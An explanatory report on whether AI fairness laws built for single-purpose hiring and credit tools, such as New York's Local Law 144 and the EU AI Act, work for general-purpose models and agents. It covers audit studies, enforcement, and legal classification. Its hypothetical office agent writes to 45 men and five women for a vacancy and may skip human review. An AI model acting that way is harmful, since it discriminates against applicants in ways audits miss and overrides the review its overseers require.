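# Do AI fairness rules written for single-purpose systems work for general-purpose models and agents?

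## What were the early AI fairness rules, and what did they assume?

AI fairness rules are laws, regulations and official guidance that aim to stop automated systems from discriminating. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe drafted the first ones between roughly 2016 and 2022, when most of the AI systems that worried them did one job each. A bank used one program to estimate whether a borrower would repay, and an employer used a different one to score job applicants. Companies have since built models that can do both jobs and thousands of others, and agents that carry out whole assignments for a user. Whether the older rules still work for these newer systems depends a lot on what their drafters assumed.

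We call this family "fairness-era rules." The term covers any rule that works this way, regardless of when it passed, so it includes Colorado's 2024 law on "high-risk" AI systems.

### How a hiring program comes to discriminate

Software can discriminate even when its programmers aren't prejudiced. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, explains the usual ways this happens. Most of the systems it discusses use machine learning, in which a computer finds characteristics that correlate with an outcome in past examples and uses those correlations to judge new cases. Somebody has to choose the outcome, and that choice can put some groups at a disadvantage. For example, a company looking for "good" employees might define them as people who rarely arrive late. If people with an immigrant background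 are poorer on average and live further from work, that definition counts against them, even when they outperform their colleagues in other ways.

A program built from past decisions can also repeat the prejudice in them. In the 1980s a British medical school used its earlier admission files to build a program for sorting applications. The program marked down women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made the earlier decisions had done the same.

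### Disparate impact and the impact ratio

A ban on deliberate discrimination does little about cases like these. A second theory in US law, *disparate impact*, fits them better. Under it, a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. The Supreme Court adopted the theory in 1971 in Griggs v. Duke Power, a case about a company that required high-school diplomas and test scores for certain jobs but couldn't show that either mattered for those jobs.

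A disparate impact claim starts from numbers, and in 1978 federal agencies gave employers a rough way to read them. Their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures contain the *four-fifths rule*: if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the rate for the most selected group, the agencies will generally take that as evidence of adverse impact. The same comparison returned decades later in a law on hiring software, the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021). The city's implementing rule calls the result the *impact ratio*:

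impact ratio = selection rate of a group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply for a job, and a screening tool advances 100 of the men and 70 of the women. The men's selection rate is 100/200 = 0.50 and the women's is 70/200 = 0.35. The women's impact ratio is 0.35/0.50 = 0.70, which is below the 0.80 rule of thumb. If the tool had advanced ten more women, the ratio would have been exactly 0.80.

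Some tools give each person a score instead of a yes or no. For those, the auditor finds the median score of the whole sample, calculates the share of each group that scored above it, and divides those shares in the same way.

A low ratio doesn't settle a legal case, since the employer can still argue that the practice is job-related and necessary. An employer can also still be liable when the ratio is above 0.80. For small groups, the ratio can change a lot with a single selection. In a sample audit that the City of New York included in its rule, a tool selected 7 of 17 Native American women, for an impact ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rule lets an auditor leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data, such as this one.

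### New York City's Local Law 144

The New York law is the clearest example of a rule built around this number. The city council passed it in November 2021, and enforcement began in July 2023. It covers any computational process, derived from machine learning or similar techniques, that issues "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation" and substantially assists or replaces human discretion in hiring or promotion. The city's rule defines "substantially assists" narrowly, to mean that the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law therefore doesn't seem to cover an employer who weighs the score equally with several other factors.

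An employer may use a covered tool only if it has had a bias audit within the past year. The auditor must be independent and can't have helped develop or distribute the tool or have a financial interest in its vendor. The audit reports selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and ethnicity, and by combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women or Asian men. It normally uses records of the tool's real use, and the auditor may use test data only where those records are insufficient. Employers must also post a summary on their websites and give candidates who live in the city ten business days' notice. A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unaudited use counts as a separate violation.

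This law requires no specific action even if an audit comes out badly, according to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), though ordinary anti-discrimination law still applies. Any effect of the audit requirement itself therefore comes through publicity.

Two other answers from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection matter for later systems. Several employers may pool their records for one audit, even if they used the tool to fill different types of positions. The law protects people who have already applied, so it does not apply when an employer uses a tool to scan a résumé bank, contact potential candidates or invite applications.

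### The European Commission's 2021 proposal

The European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, took a broader approach in its April 2021 *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the first draft of the EU's AI Act. The Commission borrowed the structure from product safety law, the rules behind the CE mark on toys and machinery. Under those rules, a manufacturer states what a product is for and checks that it is safe for that use before selling it.

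The draft's rules depend on a system's *intended purpose*, which the European Commission defined as "the use for which an AI system is intended by the provider", as set out in instructions, sales materials and technical documents. The *provider* develops the system and puts it on the market. Whoever uses it under their own authority is called the *deployer* in the final Act and was called the "user" in 2021. An annex lists purposes that make a system *high-risk*, including screening job applications, scoring creditworthiness, deciding eligibility for public benefits and assessing students.

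The provider of a high-risk system would have had to manage its risks, document it, design it so that people could oversee it, and test it against metrics chosen in advance. The training and test data had to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and the provider had to examine them for possible biases. The Commission proposed fines of up to €30 million or 6% of worldwide turnover for breaking the data rules, the same ceiling as for AI practices it wanted to ban, compared with up to €20 million or 4% for breaching other high-risk duties.

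For most uses on the list, the provider would check compliance itself, without an outside body, and then register the system in a public EU database. A *substantial modification*, meaning a later change that affected compliance or altered the intended purpose, would require a new assessment. The draft had no category for general-purpose models. The EU's legislators added one during later negotiations.

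### The Algorithmic Accountability Act bills

The closest counterpart in the US Congress has been the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which was first introduced in 2019 and has been reintroduced repeatedly. The privacy group EPIC (2025) has supported it from the start. The latest version, the U.S. Senate's *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025), would direct the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, to require companies to carry out impact assessments.

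It applies to "critical decisions", which include those about jobs, housing, credit, utilities, legal services and adoption. State laws usually use the term *consequential decision* for much the same thing. The main duties fall on companies that use automated systems in these decisions and either have more than $50 million in average annual receipts or hold identifying data on more than a million consumers, households or devices. For smaller developers that supply these companies, the receipts threshold is $5 million.

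The bill prescribes a process rather than a calculation like New York's. A company would first describe how it made the decision before automation, including the known failings of the old method. This is a sensible baseline that the New York audit lacks. The company would then compare the system's performance in testing with its performance in use, check for differences by race, sex, age, disability and other traits, consult affected groups, and try to fix serious harms. It would send the FTC a summary before deployment and another every year. Much of this is required only "to the extent possible", and a company that couldn't complete a step could record why.

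The Algorithmic Accountability Act has not become law. As of September 2026, the Senate bill had seen no action since its referral to committee in June 2025, and the House version was also still in committee, according to LegiScan's bill-tracking page, *Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2025* (2025).

### Four assumptions

These three measures differ in legal force and ambition, but they were written with a similar kind of system in mind, the *supervised classifier*. Say a vendor wants to build a tool that scores CVs. It collects 10,000 past applications, each labelled with whether the employer invited that person to interview. It trains the system on 8,000 of them, then tests it on the other 2,000, the *held-out test set*, by comparing its predictions with the employer's actual decisions.

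Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that AI tools built for a single job, which they call *task-specific*, are much easier to oversee. Evaluators know what to measure because the tool is trained to do the job it will be used for. They also know which inputs to expect, so they can test the intended uses. A second evaluator with the same data and metrics can reproduce the result. The early rules made four assumptions that depend on these properties.

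The early rules assumed that each system had a fixed task. In the 2021 proposal, high-risk status is "based on the intended purpose of the AI system". That worked well for classifiers. A system that has learned to predict interview invitations from CVs can't also approve mortgages, and a vendor that wanted to do both would usually have to build a second system. The vendor could therefore state the system's purpose honestly, and a regulator could look it up on a list of high-risk uses.

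The early rules assumed that the affected group could be identified. Providers had to report performance for the "groups of persons on which the system is intended to be used", in the European Commission's wording. New York's rule is more concrete and protects "a person who has applied for a specific employment position". Everyone a CV scorer judges is listed in a table. This matters for the arithmetic as well as the law, because a selection rate needs a denominator, which here is the number of people who applied.

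The early rules assumed a static model. New York, for example, requires an audit "no more than one year prior to the use of such tool", which makes sense only if the tool is still roughly the one the auditor examined. With a classifier, it usually was. The vendor trained the system, froze it and shipped it, and the same CV got the same score in March and October unless somebody retrained it.

These rules allowed for systems that change. The Commission wanted risk management to continue through a system's "entire lifecycle", and the Senate bill defines an impact assessment as "ongoing study and evaluation". The Commission also allowed systems to keep learning after release, provided that the provider had determined the changes in advance and documented them. But the rules assumed that change comes in distinct steps that somebody chooses and can date and assess.

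A **slice metric** is any measure of performance or outcome that an evaluator computes separately for each demographic group and then compares. The New York rule requires auditors to "calculate the selection rate for each category". The Senate bill calls for an evaluation of "any differential performance associated with consumers' race, color, sex" and other traits. A classifier gives every person the same kind of output on the same scale, so evaluators can easily sort the results by group and compare them, at least where the employer has demographic data.

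The two texts require slightly different measurements, though. A selection rate measures only the share of applicants who got through. An error rate, one common measure of performance, also requires a correct answer to compare against, and in hiring that answer is often an earlier human decision. If the British medical school had tested its program on held-out files from the same years, the program would probably have looked accurate, because those files contained the same prejudice. Selection rates would have exposed the problem. The early rules therefore had weaknesses even for the systems they fitted best.

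### General-purpose models and agents

A *general-purpose AI (GPAI) model* is trained differently. The final AI Act, as Wang and colleagues quote it, defines such a model as one "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and suitable for building into many other products. Language models are a familiar example. In *self-supervision*, the developer hides or cuts off pieces of text and trains the model to predict what is missing, so nobody has to label the data. To predict well across billions of sentences, the model has to form some internal representation of language. Users can then draw on that representation for tasks nobody trained the model to do, by describing the task in a prompt.

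A general-purpose model can both summarise contracts and rank job applicants, so its developer can't hold back a test set for every possible use. Evaluators rely instead on benchmarks, which are collections of sample questions and tasks. Wang and colleagues consider the link between benchmark results and performance on particular real tasks "often quite tenuous".

They also see a problem with applying the same rules to general-purpose models. Hiring, lending and tenant screening raise similar worries about fairness and due process, so one set of rules could reasonably cover all three. A model that also writes children's stories and computer code raises other worries that have little in common with those. Zuiderveen Borgesius had already objected to general AI regulation in 2018 because "the use of AI systems is too varied for one set of rules". The two positions are compatible, since systems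 that make decisions about people may be alike enough to regulate together even if AI as a whole has always been too varied.

An *AI agent* is an AI system, usually built on a GPAI model, that plans steps and acts through tools such as browsers, email or databases with little human involvement. The user gives it a goal. The model outputs an action, such as a web search, and the surrounding software carries it out and returns the result to the model, which then outputs the next action. The loop continues until the agent finishes or someone stops it. Unlike a classifier, which gives a person a score, an agent may send many emails before anyone checks them.

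### "Fill this vacancy"

Picture an employer with one job to fill and two ways of using AI to do it.

The first is the CV-scoring tool. The employer advertises the job, 400 people apply, and the tool scores every CV. If half the applicants are men and half are women, and 100 men and 70 women score high enough to reach the next round, the calculation from earlier gives an impact ratio of 0.70. All four assumptions hold well enough, because the tool has one purpose, the 400 applicants are the affected group, the vendor can say which version was running, and the scores can be separated by sex.

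The second is an office agent that the employer already uses for travel bookings and invoices. A manager types "fill this vacancy". The agent drafts an advertisement and picks sites to post it on. It searches a résumé bank, writes to fifty people who look promising, and answers their questions. It reads applications as they arrive, suggests interviews, and puts them in the manager's calendar. It can do all of this without producing anything that looks like a score.

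Suppose the agent writes to 45 men and five women, all fifty apply and nobody else does, and the agent advances nine of the men and one of the women. Both selection rates are 0.20, so the impact ratio is 1.00, which indicates no disparity. The imbalance came from the outreach, which Local Law 144 doesn't require anyone to audit.

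## Did the rules work for the hiring tools they were written for?

The office agent was not covered by the bias audit that New York's Local Law 144 requires, because it never had to produce a score. Looking at how the law did with the ordinary scoring tools its drafters had in mind helps show whether new technology is to blame for gaps like this. Several teams have checked, and the law did badly even with those tools, mostly for reasons that have little to do with how they work.

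### Few employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, 155 Cornell University students checked 391 employers for the audits and notices that the law requires (Wright et al., *Null Compliance*, 2024). The researchers drew the employers at random from a list mainly of companies that had hired recent Cornell graduates. The students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, about as long as a determined applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, and only 11 employers had posted both. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

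The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that an employer sent only to applicants. That doesn't explain the shortage of audits, since employers have to post those on their websites.

The other 373 employers may not have broken the law. Employers judge for themselves whether they rely on a tool heavily enough for the law to cover it, so two companies can buy the same scoring tool and only one may need an audit. An employer that posts nothing might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool falls outside the law, might be waiting for an auditor, or might have a finished audit that it prefers to keep private. Wright and colleagues call this situation *null compliance*. Outsiders can count the employers that comply, but they can't calculate a compliance rate because they don't know how many employers the law covers.

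Employers used this discretion. Of the 26 that answered a follow-up email, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One employer in the study posted an audit with a long disclaimer saying its tool wasn't covered.

In *Auditing Work*, Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) read the 46 public comments on the last draft of the city's rules and interviewed 17 experts and practitioners, many of them auditors. Civil society groups had often asked the city to drop the "substantially assist" test, warning that employers would use it to exempt themselves. Industry commenters wanted to keep the test, and the city did. Interviewees who knew the drafting process said that AI vendors and large employers had lobbied for a weaker definition.

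Employers also have a good reason not to publish their audits, because a rejected applicant's lawyer could use a low impact ratio in a discrimination case. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for ignoring the law at $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and note that a federal case could cost far more. Several audit firms said they had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The researchers also know of one employer that took down an audit showing ratios below 0.80, though it may have done so because it stopped using the tool.

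### What the posted audits measured

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The city kept no central collection, so they spent hundreds of hours searching the websites of employers, vendors and auditors. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the researchers began saving permanent copies. They collected 44 reports containing 116 audits, counting each combination of tool and job position as a separate audit.

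In 53% of those audits, at least one group had an impact ratio below 0.80. Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios were below 0.80 in their smaller sample. The two results can be reconciled because one audit contains many ratios, and a single low one puts the whole audit in the 53%. Neither result is good evidence about the tools in use across the city, because employers with bad results have a reason to hide them. Auditors said in interviews that many, and possibly most, tools on the market fall below 0.80 for some group.

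The most common problem with the audits was missing demographic data. In 83% of them, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several the unknown applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Take a group with *a* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and suppose that *x* other applicants didn't state their group. The group's true selection rate must lie between these limits:

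s ÷ (a + x) and (s + x) ÷ (a + x)

Both limits assume that all the unknown applicants belonged to this group. The lower limit assumes they were all rejected, and the upper limit assumes they all advanced.

Suppose 100 of 200 men and 80 of 200 women advance, for an impact ratio of 0.80, and another 50 applicants did not say whether they were men or women. If all 50 were women, the women's selection rate would be 80/250 = 0.32 if none of them advanced and 130/250 = 0.52 if all of them did. With the men's rate still at 0.50, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.64 to 1.04.

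By this method, 70% of the ratios could really have been below 0.80. The assumption is extreme, as the researchers acknowledge, because the applicants whose group is unknown are unlikely to all come from one group. When the researchers spread those applicants across groups in the same proportions as everyone else, the figure fell to 28%, which is probably a better guide.

Auditors told Groves and colleagues that it was still common to fill in missing data by inferring race and sex from names, although the city's rules forbid this. One client had no gender data and assumed a 50/50 split because the US population is roughly half male.

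Three-quarters of the reports used records from real hiring, but employers may pool their records, so the audit on a company's website can contain little or none of that company's own data. Gerchick and colleagues found reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, posted by JetBlue, Pfizer and others, that seemed to repeat results from the same analyses. Pooling may explain the repetition, but applicants can't tell from pooled results how the tool treats people at the company they're applying to.

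Another 16% of reports used test data, some of which was close to worthless. In at least one case, the auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores will be about the same on average for men and women, regardless of what the real tool does.

Audits of scoring tools can also miss what employers do with the scores, because the audits use the median as the dividing line and employers set their own cut-offs. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and 100 of each score above the median. The audit gives an impact ratio of 1.00. If the employer interviews only the top 40, and 30 of those are men, the selection rates are 0.15 for men and 0.05 for women, so the impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

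Repeating the audit every year helped less than it should have. Researchers found 25 reports from 2023 but could match only 13 of them with a report from 2024, and some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Without version numbers, the researchers often couldn't tell whether a tool had changed between audits.

The auditors also complained that the law places its duties on employers, while vendors often control the data and some resisted sharing it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that the guidance on choosing data was very loose, and that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Some employers had another of their own departments do the audit and called it independent. Most of the auditors still liked the spirit of the law. One compared it to a first pancake, which always comes out badly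 but has to be made before the others. Another said the audits had at least got clients thinking about how they use AI.

### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces Local Law 144. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits state and local agencies, published a review of that enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective". DCWP had examined the posted audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

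Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. They write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. They add that the 32 companies came from published lists of employers that had posted audits. Checking those companies couldn't reveal an employer that had posted nothing.

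DCWP relied on complaints to find those employers, and it received only two about hiring tools during the review period, Hoodline (2026) reports. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer. Even with a working hotline, many cases would go unreported, because applicants often don't know that a tool has scored them.

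DCWP responded that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and lacked the resources to do more. The first point is weak, given how few complaints could get through, but the second is more convincing. Vilda Vera Mayuga, the commissioner at the time, had told the City Council in June 2025 that the agency wasn't an expert in AI or discrimination, had received no new resources to fill the gap, and was taking an "education-first approach" (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*).

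Sources disagree about whether DCWP could investigate proactively. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no authority to do so, while the Comptroller concluded that it had this authority and rarely used it. The Comptroller is probably right, since DCWP itself blamed a lack of resources.

DCWP accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. It promised to route complaints properly, monitor the yearly audits and consult the city's technology office. Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to study why complaints were so rare, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 potential violations. An employer that never posted an audit would therefore still have faced little risk of enforcement.

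Enforcement may be getting tougher. Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the FTC, took over DCWP around the start of 2026, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the agency more money and staff. Levine's plan for AI emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to expect tougher enforcement and to list the automated hiring tools they use. But Levine's early priorities also include pricing and subscriptions, so the agency will have to divide its attention between those and hiring audits. A City Council bill would create a separate AI office with its own complaint portal, Hoodline reports.

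### What would change with a language model

Suppose an employer replaces its CV scorer with a general-purpose language model, asks the model to score every CV out of 100, and interviews only the top scorers. Local Law 144 should cover this because the employer is relying on a score from a machine-learning system. An auditor could calculate the impact ratio as before.

Nearly every failure described above would remain. The employer could still claim to give the score too little weight for the law to apply, and it could still keep a bad audit to itself. A misrouted complaint would be just as useless. Few employers posted audits for the older tools, so a low posting rate among employers that use language models wouldn't by itself show that the law is unsuited to those models.

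Better drafting could fix much of this. The city could require employers to file every audit in a public register, and it could put duties on vendors, as the European Commission's 2021 proposal did. Wright and colleagues would extend the law to any system that turns applicants' data into a simple score or ranking, regardless of how much weight the employer gives it. That change would close the largest loophole, and the law would then cover a language model that scores CVs. The law still wouldn't clearly cover a model that writes a paragraph about each applicant, or the office agent that only puts interviews in a manager's calendar.

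Some of the four assumptions were already doubtful for ordinary hiring tools. Employers know who applied but often don't know applicants' race or sex, so comparisons between groups rely on incomplete data. Using a language model doesn't change this, because applicants can still leave those questions blank. Auditors also failed to record which version of a tool they had tested, which matters more if the model changes often.

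The fixed-task assumption would be the least realistic one for a language model. Pooling employers' data treats a tool as the same at every company, which was already doubtful when employers chose different cut-offs. With a language model, each employer can also write its own instructions. One might ask for the applicants with the most relevant experience and another for those who would "fit in with the team". The city could require auditors to pool only employers with similar cut-offs, but deciding which instructions are similar enough would be much harder.

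## Can a rule tied to one purpose cover a model that has none?

Two employers who give the same language model different instructions are in effect using different hiring tools. This complicates New York's pooled audits, and it's a bigger problem for the EU's AI Act, which bases its high-risk duties on the provider's intended use. The vendor of a CV scorer can state that use in a sentence, but the developer of a language model can't, and a company that sells an agent for general office work will struggle to.

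### Where the idea comes from

In *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, Boine and Rolnick (2023) illustrate the product safety idea behind intended purpose with geotextiles, the permeable fabrics that builders use to reinforce or drain ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. In consumer law, purpose can also determine whether a product is acceptable. A French court cancelled the sale of a pony offered for competitions because it was two centimetres too tall to enter them, though its height would not have mattered to most pony buyers.

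### How purpose works in the AI Act

A company that sells a CV scorer compares the scorer's stated use with Annex III of the Act, which lists high-risk uses in eight areas. Under Article 6, a system intended for a listed use is high-risk unless an exception applies. Recruitment is on the list, so the scorer is high-risk.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call the intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" at this point. Having a person check the scores doesn't change the classification. It also doesn't matter whether anyone has used the system yet, because the provider has to classify it before putting it on the market.

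Under Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that only performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions, or prepares material for a later assessment. The provider decides whether its system qualifies, but it must write down its reasons and register the system. It can't exempt a system that profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their likely performance at work, as a CV scorer does.

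Article 9, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, then requires the provider to assess the risks of using the system as intended and those that may emerge under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". Such misuse is any use outside the intended purpose that results from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, an employer might run the CV scorer on existing staff to decide whom to lay off. The stated purpose separates normal use from misuse and limits both to a manageable number of cases.

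Purpose also affects how accurate the system has to be. The draft Act that Boine and Rolnick discuss required testing against metrics and thresholds "appropriate to the intended purpose", so a hiring tool might need to be more accurate than an app that recognises songs. The European Commission still treats purpose as important for judging whether a high-risk system meets its requirements.

Providers don't have to do any of this yet. The amending regulation, available on the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page, took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. The duties for Annex III systems now start on 2 December 2027. The draft guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026).

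### The vacancy-filling agent, step by step

Suppose a vendor sells an agent specifically for recruitment. The draft guidelines and the European Commission's online examples include systems that do most of this agent's steps on their own.

| Step | How the Commission would treat a system built only for this step |
|---|---|
| Writes the job description | Exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and qualifications; high-risk if the system works out the qualifications itself |
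| Chooses where to advertise | Not a listed use if it picks websites by their content; high-risk if it targets people by characteristics such as age or background |
| Searches a résumé bank and picks people to contact | High-risk |
| Acknowledges applications | Exempt |
| Reads applications and suggests interviews | High-risk |
| Puts interviews in the calendar | Exempt |

The vendor couldn't avoid high-risk classification by splitting the agent into six modules and claiming an exemption for half of them. The European Commission would treat linked components as one system if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose, and it explicitly applies this to agents. Classification therefore works well here, and better than in New York, because the EU rules would cover résumé-bank searches, which Local Law 144 doesn't. The EU rules would cover an agent that wrote to 45 men and five women.

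The remaining steps also work reasonably well. The vendor can list the ways a recruitment agent might treat people unfairly, decide how good its shortlists need to be, and test the agent on sample vacancies. Testing the outreach would be harder than testing a scorer, because the agent may search differently each time, but the vendor still knows what it is testing.

The employer in the earlier example bought the office agent for travel bookings and invoices, but the agent can do everything in the table. Its vendor says it "helps with office work".

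Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, if a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the system's intended purpose includes those uses. The Commission would apply this especially where such uses are feasible and foreseeable. This reverses a November 2021 proposal by the Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments. Under that proposal, general-purpose systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", as Boine and Rolnick recount.

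The office agent is therefore classified as high-risk, but the later steps go wrong. If its intended purpose includes hiring, marking exams and judging loan applications, very little counts as misuse. The vendor has to assess the risks of every listed use that the agent could feasibly perform. There is also no single accuracy target for the agent, because a buyer can infer little from a good result in one of those jobs about how it would do in the others.

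### Why the later steps fail

Boine and Rolnick trace the problem to the high-risk duties' assumption that "the purpose comes first, and the system comes second". A provider is supposed to choose training data that represents the people its system will be used on, which it can't do if it doesn't know who they are. There are also too many possibilities for it to prepare for them all.

The problem already existed when the Commission published its proposal in April 2021, because OpenAI had released GPT-3, a language model with no particular purpose, ten months earlier. Boine and Rolnick think the Commission was following its own policy paper from February 2020, which reflected a debate about statistical tools such as COMPAS, a program that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend. Researchers later got a language model to reproduce COMPAS scores, so a model that nobody had built to assess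 defendants could do the job that had worried lawmakers.

Wang and colleagues begin their diagnosis with evaluation. Tests of task-specific systems can be targeted, well scoped and reproducible. A general model undermines all three because it has no set task and its inputs can be almost anything. Its behaviour also depends heavily on how somebody has prompted or fine-tuned it, so the same model can behave differently on what looks like the same task.

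Even an excellent test of the model would miss the effects of the people and institutions around it. Wang and colleagues call the mistake of evaluating a system apart from these surroundings the *framing trap*. They think it is largely unavoidable when testing the model, because the surroundings differ with every use. For example, a test of how well a model summarises CVs is of little help in judging an agent that decides which CVs to open.

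They expect rules aimed at the model to have a similar weakness, and to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance". A single rule for hiring, legal drafting and coding has to leave out the details that make each one risky. That leaves mostly technical criteria, such as the model's size or the computing power used to train it. Regulators can measure these easily, but they are often poor guides to harm.

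Wang and colleagues give the example of California's SB 1047, a bill vetoed by the governor that would have made developers assess before release whether a model could cause or materially enable critical harm. They object that real harm depends on how people and organisations use the model. This seems right for hiring but less convincing for something like weapons development, where the knowledge in the model may matter more than who deploys it.

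A rule can also cover general-purpose models but set requirements that are hard to apply to them. New Mexico's HB 60 defines AI broadly enough to include language models, yet it requires disclosure of the "factors in the data" that produce an output. A lender could list those factors for a credit score with 20 inputs, but it's hard to see what the list would contain for a paragraph from a model trained on billions of sentences.

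### Are agents worse?

In *Agentic AI and the Limits of Risk-Based Regulation*, Faroldi (2026) raises a further problem for the office agent. The AI Act's approach to risk assumes that a system has a defined purpose, a limited set of foreseeable misuses, and harms whose likelihood and severity can be estimated. Faroldi argues that none of these assumptions holds for general agents, and that more data or more careful testing won't fix this.

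An agent is valuable because it does whatever the user needs. "Helping users" describes its purpose accurately but is too broad to help identify risks, and any purpose narrow enough to help would misdescribe the product. A single-purpose product such as a coffee machine can be misused in a limited number of ways, but misuse of an agent is open-ended because it can combine ordinary actions in sequences its developer never considered. The likelihood of harm is also hard to estimate in advance because the agent changes its surroundings as it works. For example, after it emails a candidate or moves money, its next step carries different risks.

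The argument about purpose is the strongest of these. The other two depend a great deal on what the agent can reach. An agent that can only read a calendar can't search a résumé bank, however inventive it is. Faroldi accepts this for agents in restricted settings, such as a coding agent confined to a test environment. There, an evaluator could write down the rules that the agent must not break and add up the chances of breaking each one:

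expected violations per task = p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ

Suppose a recruitment agent must never reject an applicant without human review and must never filter a search by age. If it breaks the review rule in 2% of vacancies and the age rule in 1%, the total is 0.03 violations per vacancy. The advantage of this measure over the Act's method is that an evaluator can state the rules without first naming a purpose. But someone still has to estimate the percentages, and Faroldi doesn't think that is possible for a fully general agent.

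Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents under EU Law*, are more optimistic about sorting agents into legal categories. They argue that an agent's legal position depends on the field it works in, its external actions, and whose rights those actions affect. A customer-service agent that answers questions and issues refunds isn't normally high-risk, but it becomes so if a company builds it into credit or insurance decisions. They advise providers to start with a complete inventory of the agent's actions, connected systems and affected people. This is practical for a customer-service agent but helps less with an office agent with a browser and an email account. The inventory would show that the office agent can send emails, but not whether it will send them to job candidates.

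### What happens when the provider rules a use out

The office agent's vendor could try to avoid the high-risk rules by saying that the agent is not for hiring. The European Commission has tried to stop vendors from doing this with only a line in the terms of service. The limits have to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of the provider's materials, including its examples and marketing. A vendor that bans recruitment in its terms but advertises to recruiters would still have a high-risk system.

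If a vendor consistently excludes a listed use from the system's intended purpose, though, the system "cannot be classified as high-risk" under Annex III, according to the European Commission. Managers may still type "fill this vacancy", and the vendor may be able to predict that they will. But Article 9's duty to consider foreseeable misuse applies only to high-risk systems, so a vendor that successfully excludes hiring has no duty under that article to consider what happens when customers ignore the exclusion.

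Under Article 25 of the Act, a customer that changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on a provider's obligations. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) describes the principle as accountability following control. The employer controls what the system is used for, but the vendor still controls the software, and the employer may need the vendor's help to test it.

Article 25 normally requires the original provider to give that help by sharing technical documentation, explaining known limitations and failure modes, and giving access for testing. But according to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, none of this applies if the provider clearly specified that its system was not to be changed into a high-risk one. The employer that ignored the exclusion would have a provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them. That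 is a reasonable penalty for a large company that knew what it was doing, but a firm with 20 staff probably wouldn't realise it had become a provider.

The AI Act defines intended purpose by what the provider wrote, so someone could argue that a manager's three-word instruction doesn't change it. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives repurposing an ordinary system for a high-risk area as an example of how a system can move into a stricter category. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which will need to clarify whether an instruction is enough to change the intended purpose.

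### The employer supplies the purpose

Most of this objection can be answered, because a language model has no fixed purpose but the person using it usually does. An employer that sets up an agent to rank warehouse applicants has chosen one of the uses on the EU's list, even though the same model can also write poems. Wang and colleagues point out that the law doesn't generally hold telephone makers responsible for crimes that people organise by phone. The law can also forbid an employer to discriminate in phone interviews without first assigning the telephone an intended purpose.

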